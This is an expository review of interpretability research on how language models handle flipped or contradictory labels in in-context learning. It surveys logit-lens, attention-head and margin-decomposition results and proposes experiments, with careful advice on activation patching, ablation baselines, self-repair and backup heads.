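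The disagreement is partly about what counts as overriding. Wei and colleagues tested whether accuracy drops below chance, which can happen even when the model's confidence in its answers is quite low.

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, eight SST-2 demonstrations. With ordinary labels, it scored 92.5%. With flipped labels, it split almost evenly, giving the ordinary answer 47.4% of the time and the demonstrated one 52.6%, although the prompt also included an instruction to classify sentiment, which favours the ordinary meaning. The paper's "override rate" counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so a rate of exactly zero doesn't support Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size can't remap labels.

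### A correct answer that later layers undo

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the conflict inside the model by applying the logit lens to eleven models on 14 classification datasets. They used up to 40 demonstrations, with labels either all correct or consistently swapped between classes. For two-class tasks, they counted a prediction as correct if the right label's probability was above its median over the dataset. This cancels any constant preference for one label, so output-format priming can't affect the score.

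In the 28-layer GPT-J, accuracy was similar for correct and exchanged labels up to about layer 13, then diverged sharply on all but two datasets. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better accuracy with exchanged labels than running the whole model. On tasks with more than two classes, more demonstrations made the model choose the specific wrong label that they assigned to the query's class, so its errors weren't just random.

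To find the cause, Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of late components to zero and averaged accuracy over the 14 datasets.

| Late components removed | GPT-J, exchanged labels | GPT-J, correct labels | GPT-NeoX, exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% | 45.2% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% | 44.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% | 44.4% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, late attention accounts for nearly all the accuracy lost because of late layers. Removing late components made almost no difference in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. Even after the removal, GPT-J stayed about 17 points below its accuracy with correct labels, so swapped labels also reduce accuracy in earlier layers or by other means.

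They then looked for individual heads that attend to the labels of demonstrations in the query's class. If $A_{\text{match}}$ is a head's total attention to those labels and $A_{\text{other}}$ its attention to the rest, its score is

$$A_{\text{match}} - \frac{A_{\text{other}}}{\text{number of labels} - 1}$$

With equal numbers of demonstrations per class, a head that attends to all labels equally scores zero. Halawi and colleagues selected the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, using only a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. Removing these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and exchanged labels by 38.9% on average across the 14 real datasets, while removing random heads barely reduced it. By the averages in the table, removing every late head reduces the gap by about 40%, so these five seem to account for most of that effect. On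 the toy task, the five heads raised the exchanged label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while for random heads the difference was close to zero.

The heads that Halawi and colleagues call "false induction heads" do matched copying, and only the labels they copy are false. With correct labels, the same heads would copy the right answer. Removing them in that setting lowered accuracy by only about 1.3 points, probably because the word's meaning leads to the same label.

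A further test suggests that GPT-J's later layers may be renaming the query's class to match the prompt, rather than suppressing a right answer the model knows by layer 13. When the SST-2 labels were "A" and "B", stopping early no longer did better than guessing. Halawi and colleagues take this as evidence that the truth of the labels matters, and that the model isn't simply learning new names for the classes. But the middle layers could represent sentiment in a form close to ordinary sentiment words, as Sun and colleagues found with digits as labels. The lens could then recover the class as an answer only when the labels are themselves sentiment words. On this reading, a mid-layer "positive" is the ordinary name for the query's class, and later layers replace it with the prompt's name. Since a flipped prompt consistently uses "negative" for praise, this replacement would be consistent with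 the demonstrations.

On SST-2, accuracy rose and then fell in only ten of fifteen prompt formats. Even with correct demonstrations, stopping at the layer where the curves diverge improved accuracy on most datasets, so some of the late loss isn't caused by contradictory demonstrations.

### When every demonstration has the same wrong label

Liu's prompts with eight "cat" labels before a description of a dog create a cruder conflict. Six models, with up to 8 billion parameters, got at most 12% of these queries right. In Qwen3-8B, changing one label from "cat" to "dog" raised accuracy from 0% to 42%. One label out of eight gives the model little information about how to tell dogs from cats, but it does show that "dog" is a possible answer, so much of this effect looks like blind copying or priming.

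In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the outputs of four heads with those from a prompt with correctly labelled demonstrations. This closed 87.6% of the gap in the probability of "dog" between the two prompts. However, "dog" averaged only about 44% even with the correct labels, so the patch made "dog" a plausible answer again without making the model good at recognising dogs. Removing the heads that contributed most directly to "cat" didn't weaken the effect, so other heads can evidently produce it too.

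*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) put a single wrong label among correct ones and measured how much each head's direct support for the right answer fell. In Qwen3-4B, the most affected heads were mainly in late layers. But Gao and Gao found that late heads write most of the answer in that model anyway, so a measure of direct support will tend to pick them out.

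### Splitting the margin in two

Gao and Gao measured how strongly the demonstrations and the words' meanings each influence the model's answer. They wrote prompts with twelve demonstrations for four distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, questions or statements, and good or bad experiences. Each prompt had a version with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and a version with those labels swapped. They counted a label as correct if the demonstrations assigned it to the query's class, so the margin is positive when the model follows the swapped labels.

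Let $R$ be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows the words' meaning. With natural labels they point the same way, and with flipped labels they oppose each other:

$$\text{natural} = R + P, \qquad \text{flipped} = R - P$$

Half the sum of the two margins is therefore $R$, and half the difference is $P$. In Qwen3-4B the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats:

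$$R = \frac{5.40 + 0.35}{2} \approx 2.87, \qquad P = \frac{5.40 - 0.35}{2} \approx 2.52$$

A margin of 5.40 nats means the correct label is about 220 times as probable as the other. With flipped labels, the ratio is only 1.4. If the words' meaning had no effect, the demonstrations would make the ratio about 18.

The two parts were also similar in size in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Across the three models, $R$ was between 2.7 and 2.9 nats and $P$ was between 2.2 and 2.7 nats.

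The split assumes that flipping the labels reverses the pull of meaning without changing the strength of either part. Suppose that meaning always contributes 2.5 nats, but the demonstrations contribute 3 with natural labels and only 1 with flipped ones, because the contradiction makes the labels harder to retrieve. The margins would be 5.5 and −1.5, and the formulas would give $R = 2$ and $P = 3.5$, overstating the pull of meaning by 1 nat. $R$ and $P$ are best read as averages over the two kinds of prompt.

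### Is the meaning part separate from the copying?

Gao and Gao conclude that the meaning part lies outside the circuit that retrieves labels from the prompt. Removing all the MLPs except a few late ones lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and by 1.1 with symbols like "foo". If both figures are for Qwen3-4B, where the intact margins were 5.40 and 1.62, the removal eliminated about 70% of each, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Arbitrary labels have no meaning part, so these MLPs must also do something that both kinds of label need. But 3.8 nats is more than all of $R$, so some of that loss must have come from $P$, unless the removal reversed the demonstrations' effect.

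Another experiment kept the outputs of 189 named heads and the late MLPs at the final position, and replaced the other heads' outputs there with outputs from comparable prompts. In Qwen3-4B, $R$ hardly changed (−0.16 nats, 95% interval −0.71 to 0.38), whereas keeping 189 random heads eliminated it. This test needed a larger circuit than arbitrary labels did, so Gao and Gao added 110 heads that matter when the label is an ordinary word. They suggest that a word like "animal" can reach the output through many more heads than an arbitrary token can.

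However, the meaning part seems to depend on some of the same heads. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, keeping only the named heads caused no detectable loss of $P$, but keeping only random heads removed 5.98 of its 6.75 nats. This is probably because both routes use attention heads to bring the query's class to the final position and differ only in how they name it. If so, "outside the circuit" describes only the naming step of the path from the query to the word.

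### Model size and instruction tuning

Gao and Gao repeated the measurement on four base models from the Qwen3 family. The table gives the results in nats.

| Parameters | Natural labels | Flipped labels | Follows demonstrations ($R$) | Follows meaning ($P$) | $P/R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
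| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |

Both parts grow with model size, but $R$ grows faster, so the flipped margin rises from about zero to just over 1 nat. This offers a simpler explanation of Wei and colleagues' result. A larger model needn't have acquired a new mechanism for following flipped labels, because both parts are already present at 0.6 billion parameters. A gradual change in their balance can look like a new ability once the demonstrations outweigh the words' meaning. However, the evidence only covers models up to 8 billion parameters, while the largest PaLM model had 540 billion.

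Gao and Gao also partly credit the "brakes", the heads that normally hold down the most recent label. In these prompts, many of them also hold down the meaning part. The effects of removing these heads one at a time add up to 1.73 nats in the smallest model and 4.03 in the largest, and Gao and Gao single out this total as the one that rises in step with the flipped margin. But the readers' total effect also increases at every size, from 2.08 to 5.94 nats. With only four models, it is hard to tell which trend matters. The totals also aren't fully comparable across sizes, because the screen covered 288 heads in the two smaller models and 640 in the larger ones.

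Instruction tuning changed the strength of the pulls much more than their balance. In the tuned Qwen3-4B, $R$ was 7.30 nats and $P$ was 6.75, both roughly 2.5 times their values in the base model, while the ratio $P/R$ rose only from 0.88 to 0.92. Gao and Gao had expected only the meaning part to grow, which would have matched the PaLM result more closely. The average flipped margin was still small, at 0.55 nats. But because the two opposing pulls are each about seven nats, a modest imbalance between them on a particular prompt could make the model very confident in either answer.

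### Where a decoded "positive" comes from

If Qwen3-4B's average margins held for the film prompt, the final hidden state would favour "positive" by 5.40 nats with natural labels. A little over half of that would come from the demonstrations and the rest from the word's meaning. The output step combines both contributions into a single difference between two scores, so neither a list with "positive" at the top nor the exact scores can show how much came from each.

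With flipped labels, the demonstrations would push the model towards "negative" by 2.87 nats for a positive query, and the words' meaning would push it towards "positive" by 2.52. The lens would then show almost equal scores for the two labels, as it would under output-format priming, even though the model had classified the query and both pushes depended on its class. The difference between the labels would also vary little from query to query, so it might not appear among the leading singular vectors.

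## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Seven experiments together come close to separating all the explanations, though no single one does. Suppose we decode a direction at the final colon and find "positive" and "negative" in the resulting list. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for this result. In "naming by meaning", the purest form of task computation, the model works out the query's class and gets the label from the word's ordinary meaning, without using the labels in the demonstrations.

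| Explanation | Change only the query | What the direction follows | Fresh arbitrary labels | One demonstration changes class | Correct label removed | State patched in from a run with other labels | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind copying | no change | last or most frequent label | last or most frequent one wins | no change | a wrong label wins | no switch to the source's class | pull towards one label shrinks |
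| Matched copying | label switches | query's class | correct one wins | margin falls | correct label has no support | receiving prompt's word for the source's class | guessing among the labels |
| Format priming | no change | neither | all rise equally | no change | all allowed labels rise equally | no switch | other words overtake the labels |
| Naming by meaning | label switches | query's class | guessing among them | no change | correct label wins | a switch only if the receiving labels have a fitting meaning | guessing among the labels |

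Each test should record both the margin and the total probability of the allowed labels, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has stopped answering with the allowed labels or can no longer identify the correct one.

### Five tests that need only new prompts

The cheapest test keeps the demonstrations fixed and replaces the query with one of the other class, in the same template and of about the same length. Let $d$ be the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". Then

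$$\text{follows the query} = \frac{d_{\text{good}} - d_{\text{bad}}}{2}, \qquad \text{ignores the query} = \frac{d_{\text{good}} + d_{\text{bad}}}{2}$$

Blind copying and any general preference for one of the words contribute only to the second part. If the first part is near zero over many queries, neither matched copying nor naming by meaning explains the label words, and the remaining tests are hardly worth running. If the first part is large, only matched copying and naming by meaning remain as explanations, and this result doesn't distinguish between them.

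The second test can reuse these runs if they include many sets of demonstrations. For the decoded direction $u$, one fits

$$u \cdot h = b_0 + b_1\,\text{class} + b_2\,\text{last} + b_3\,\text{frequency} + \text{error}$$

Here class and last are 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and frequency is the share of "positive" labels minus the share of "negative" ones. A large $b_1$ means the direction follows the query's class, while a large $b_2$ or $b_3$ suggests blind copying. If all three are near zero, priming is still possible. The fit works only if the demonstrations are independent of the query. In Yu and Ananiadou's main experiment, the last label was always the right answer, so class and last would have been identical. The test also can't distinguish matched copying from naming by meaning, and it doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

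Drawing two unrelated tokens for each prompt and assigning them to the classes at random, as Pan and colleagues did, partly separates naming by meaning from matched copying. The margin should be zero if the model names by meaning and positive if it uses matched copying. Each label should occur at least twice, because some models rarely retrieve labels when none of them repeats. A positive margin shows that the model can look labels up, but it may still name "positive" by its meaning when that word is available. The experiment should also check the decoded words, as Sun and colleagues did with digits as labels.

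The fourth test keeps the ordinary labels but replaces one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class, leaving its label unchanged. The control uses a different sentence of the same class and length as the original. If only the first change lowers the margin, the model is using the pairing of sentences with labels, which favours matched copying over the other three explanations. However, the altered demonstration now has a wrong label, which could make the model less confident for other reasons. Running the same test with arbitrary labels helps, because no arbitrary label is wrong in itself.

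In the last of these tests, no demonstration has the test input's correct label, so a model that still prefers that label is choosing it by its meaning. If the model prefers a label it was shown, the result is harder to interpret, because the labels shown can outweigh an answer the model has worked out. Tasks with several classes are better for this test, because with only two, every demonstration has the same wrong label.

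### Two tests that change the model's internal state

The sixth test is the patch that Tao and colleagues used, which moves the hidden state at the final colon between runs with different labels and different queries. They use patches between runs with the same labels as a baseline, and call a success rate of at least 70% adequate and at least 90% very strong. Success rules out blind copying and priming. It also rules out naming by meaning if the receiving run's labels are arbitrary, but if they are meaningful, such as "good" and "bad", success is consistent with both matched copying and naming by meaning.

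The seventh test removes the decoded direction itself. With $u$ scaled to length one and $\mu$ the average hidden state, the edit is

$$h' = h - \big(u \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\,u$$

One experiment moves every query to the average position along $u$. If accuracy falls to guessing but the model still answers with labels, the direction helped to choose between them. If the model answers with unrelated words but still ranks the two labels in the same order, the direction contributed to priming. If the only change is that the model stops favoring the last label, the direction contributed to blind copying. The experiment can't distinguish matched copying from naming by meaning, since both need the query's class.

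Removing a random direction is too weak a control. In a hidden state with 8,192 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/8,192 of the variance, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the part the real edit removes. Liang and colleagues ran this kind of control on a small looped transformer. Replacing certain states with outdated ones cut its accuracy to 9.4%. Adding one direction back restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%.

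The size of the change also matters. In their first attempt, Gao and Gao pushed a small trained transformer along a direction by several times the natural gap between the two kinds of prompt. A push that large in a random direction also destroyed the margin.

If $u$ points from one label's unembedding vector to the other's, removing it in the last layer lowers the margin whichever explanation is true, because the output step uses that direction directly to compute the margin. The experiment should instead remove $u$ at the layer where the label word first appears, then compare the total change in the margin with the change that remains when the later layers' outputs are held at their original values. The difference is the part of the effect that passed through later computation.

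### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model sees twelve labelled film reviews, six favourable and six unfavourable, and then a favourable query review to classify. The margin is always the score of the label for praise minus the score of the other label, even after the query changes.

| Manipulation | Margin (nats) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | none |
| Query becomes a bad review | −1.8 | 2.0 with another good review |
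| Last demonstration is "positive" | 2.1 | 1.9 when it is "negative" |
| Fresh arbitrary labels | 0.9 | 0.0 with labels shuffled among the demonstrations |
| One demonstration changes class | 1.6 | 2.0 with a same-class sentence |
| "Positive" removed from the prompt | 0.5 | −2.4 with a bad review as the query |
| State patched from a "positive"/"negative" run with a bad review into the fresh-label run | −0.7 | 0.9 with a good review as the source |
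| Direction removed | 0.6 | 1.9 with a random vector of the same length |

The part of the margin that follows the query is (2.0 + 1.8)/2 = 1.9 nats, and the part that ignores it is 0.1. Blind copying therefore contributes very little, which is consistent with the small effect of the last label. The model can look up labels, since it does well with arbitrary ones. It also looks up ordinary labels, since changing one demonstration's class lowers the margin by 0.4 nats. But it ranks "positive" higher even when the prompt contains only "negative", so it can also name the class by meaning. The patch shows that the state held the class in a form that works with other labels, and the last row shows that the decoded direction helps determine the answer.

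The verdict is that the model works out the class and then names it by both routes. The 0.9 and 0.5 figures come from different prompts, so they don't give each route's share. Flipping the labels and splitting the margin as Gao and Gao did would give a rough estimate of the shares. If the flipped margin were 0.2, the demonstrations would account for 1.1 nats and the words' meaning for 0.9. The margins can't measure how much priming there is.

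### Patches that succeed in any transformer

Activation patching depends on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about model internals, lists three: that the chosen components cover all the relevant pathways, that the patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and that the measurement captures the property of interest. Some patches are guaranteed to succeed even if these assumptions are false.

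The clearest case is swapping the two labels throughout a prompt, then patching the swapped prompt's keys and values into the original run at the label tokens in every layer. Every other position starts with the same vector in both prompts. In the first layer, these positions attend only to one another and to the label tokens, whose keys and values now come from the swapped prompt. They therefore end the layer with the same vectors as in the swapped prompt. The same holds for every later layer, so the model gives the same answer as it would for the swapped prompt.

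Gao and Gao point out that this holds even for a transformer with random weights, and for any set of changed positions. A perfect result shows only that the code works, so they take their evidence from narrower patches.

### What to put in place of a removed output

The value that replaces a component's output can determine the result of an ablation. Gao and Gao tested whether a named set of 67 heads was enough to produce the answer by replacing the outputs of all other heads at the final position. When they used averages over natural text as replacements, the margin on prompts with rare-word labels fell from +1.13 to −0.79 nats. It fell about as far when they kept a random set of 67 heads (−0.83) or no heads at all (−0.82). The replacements were about 2.5 times further from the heads' usual outputs than averages over similar prompts would have been, and they disrupted the model so much that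 the test couldn't rank one set of heads above another.

Averages over similar prompts can also mislead. Gao and Gao stored several versions of each prompt in a row, each with different labels, and at first took replacement outputs from the next prompt in the list. For some prompts, the next one had the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the replacement supplied the opposite mapping. For others, it had different labels but the same mapping, which could only help. Correcting this moved one result from 0.49 nats above the intact model to 0.28 nats below it. The replacement should come from a prompt with the same label pair and the same mapping.

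Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a useful way to check how strong an ablation is. Suppose that a component's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt of the other class, with midpoint $m$. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the component the other class's value. If the two classes' activations are 5 and 3, the midpoint is 4, and setting the 5 to zero is a dose of −4. So zero ablation here pushes the component well past the other class's value, in addition to removing the class information.

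Replacing an activation with an average can also overshoot. If a pair has activations of 4.6 and 4.4 and the average over all prompts is 4, using that average in place of 4.6 gives a dose of −5. Using each pair's midpoint avoids both problems.

### States the model never produces

Patching may create a state that no prompt would produce, and the later layers may respond to it unusually. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching can produce such states. Suppose that natural states for one class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove a similar result for almost any shape, and found that three common kinds of intervention produced states outside the usual distribution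 in practice.

This does no harm if the unusual part doesn't affect the later layers. But if the state activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and that pathway happens to produce the predicted answer, the patch will appear to confirm an explanation that is false for ordinary prompts. Patching a whole hidden state, as Tao and colleagues did, reduces the risk because the model produced that vector on another prompt. But combining that vector with the receiving prompt's other positions is still artificial.

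A software library called *reward-lens* (2026) offers an automatic check. For a patched activation $a$, it computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the activation is given the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of natural ones:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

The library flags activations with a distance above 2, and marks them as a serious concern if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the prompts. But a distance threshold of 2 suits only activations with very few dimensions. For normally distributed activations with 100 dimensions, the average of $D^2$ is 100, so an ordinary activation has a distance of about 10. A better threshold is a distance that nearly all natural activations fall below, measured on activations that weren't used to fit the mean and covariance.

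### Components that compensate

Removing a component can have little effect because other components compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. Often a later attention layer then raised the original answer's score more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower that score did so less. For the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the drop in the score.

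Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single heads on ordinary text too. It was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Some of it is a side effect of the final rescaling, which divides the last hidden state by its size. Removing a head tends to shrink that state, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. If the size was $S$ before and $S'$ after, and the head's removal directly changes a score $L$ by $\Delta$, the new score is

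$$L' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(L + \Delta)$$

In an invented example with a score of 15, a direct loss of 0.3 and a ratio of 1.02, the new score is 14.994, so the loss almost vanishes. With a margin of 2 instead, the result is 1.734, close to the 1.70 expected without any rescaling. Measuring the margin between two labels therefore avoids most of this problem. This may partly explain why Rushing and Nanda, who measured the correct token's score, attribute around 30% of a head's direct effect to this kind of repair, while Ahmad and colleagues, who measured a margin, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it.

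Backup heads can hide the effect of removing a head, even when an experiment measures the margin. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Removing the three main heads that copy the name changed a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

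To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each remaining head, first in the intact model and then with the main heads already removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen head that wasn't one 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method finds backups for particular heads and not just heads that react to any disturbance. Researchers whose ablation has little effect can use this method to check for backups before concluding that the ablated heads don't matter.

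Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation isn't a response to damage. For example, if an early component adds 1 nat to the right answer and a later one always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the first adds, removing the first also ends the subtraction. The margin therefore falls by only 0.3 nats, which makes the later component look as if it compensated for the removal.

They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four instruction-tuned models by varying the dose of a component instead of only removing it. Of 81 later directions, 68 had contributions that changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of those opposed the component. The proportion may not be typical, because they chose directions that decode to words about truth and falsehood.

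This distinction affects how to interpret a small ablation effect. If the later component only subtracts, 0.3 nats correctly measures how much the answer depends on the first component, though it understates what that component writes. If a dormant backup has taken over, 0.3 nats understates the first component's role in the intact model. Partly ablating the first component, by varying amounts, can help tell these cases apart, because a backup that switches on only after serious damage should put a bend in the plot of effect against amount ablated, instead of leaving it a straight line.

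### Heads that matter only as a group

Even without compensation, testing heads one at a time can miss a mechanism. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 when two heads are intact and 0 when they are ablated, and suppose the margin is $x + y - xy$. Removing either head alone leaves the margin at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and Arbour, 2026) shows that the standard patching measure always includes such interactions, so a component's apparent importance depends on the state of the others. The interactions are negligible when the model responds almost linearly to the patch, and they grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement.

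Gao and Gao removed 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B one at a time. No removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and all but 17 changed it by 0.03 or less. But when they took the 24 heads whose separate removal had raised the margin most and removed them together on new prompts, the margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. A test plan should therefore include removing heads in groups as well as one at a time.

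### More classes, longer labels and free answers

With more than two classes, a single margin can't describe the answer. The mapping score of Yang, Cho and Inoue averages the correct label's lead over each wrong one, which can hide a high-scoring wrong label. For example, leads of 3, 3 and −1 average about 1.7, although the model's answer is wrong. Researchers should therefore also report the smallest lead. When the query changes from class A to class B, label B's score should rise relative to every other label's, because a fall in label A's score alone could mean only that the model has become unsure.

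Two of the internal tests also need adjusting. The differences between $K$ labels span up to $K - 1$ dimensions, so removing one direction may leave most of the class information. The test should remove the whole subspace and compare the effect with that of removing other subspaces of the same dimension. For the patching test, a random guess among the labels other than the receiving run's original answer would be right $1/(K-1)$ of the time, or 33% with four classes.

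Adding classes while keeping the prompt the same length also makes matched copying harder to detect, because each class has fewer demonstrations. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that match most sharply put 60% to 80% of their attention on matching labels with two classes, but only about 45% with six.

If a label has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum over those tokens, each given the ones before it:

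$$\log p(\text{label}) = \sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Longer labels usually get lower totals, so how much the margin changes between two conditions is more informative than the margin itself. A lens at the final colon shows only the label's first token. If both labels begin with the same token, researchers have to add the shared part to the prompt and run the tests where the labels first differ. In Gao and Gao's prompts, the first token of a two-token label carried the class information that later heads matched, so a patch in those prompts should include that token.

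Spelling variants create a similar difficulty, because a model may split its probability between "true", "True" and "TRUE". Ahmad and colleagues average the scores of all the single-token variants, which gives a rare spelling as much weight as a common one. Adding up the variants' probabilities instead would give more weight to the spellings the model is more likely to use.

Free-form answers have no list of allowed labels, so format priming is hard even to define. Experimenters can still measure a margin by writing two complete answers that differ in a single word, such as "The film was a delight" and "The film was a bore", and comparing their probabilities. But the model might never write either sentence, so experimenters also need to let it answer freely and have someone classify the verdicts without knowing which condition produced them.

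Researchers can test for copying in such answers by paraphrasing the demonstrations and checking whether the model's wording changes while its verdict stays the same. Patching is the hardest test to adapt, because after the first word the model can attend to the original query again and work out a new answer. A single patch at the final colon therefore tests little more than how the answer begins.
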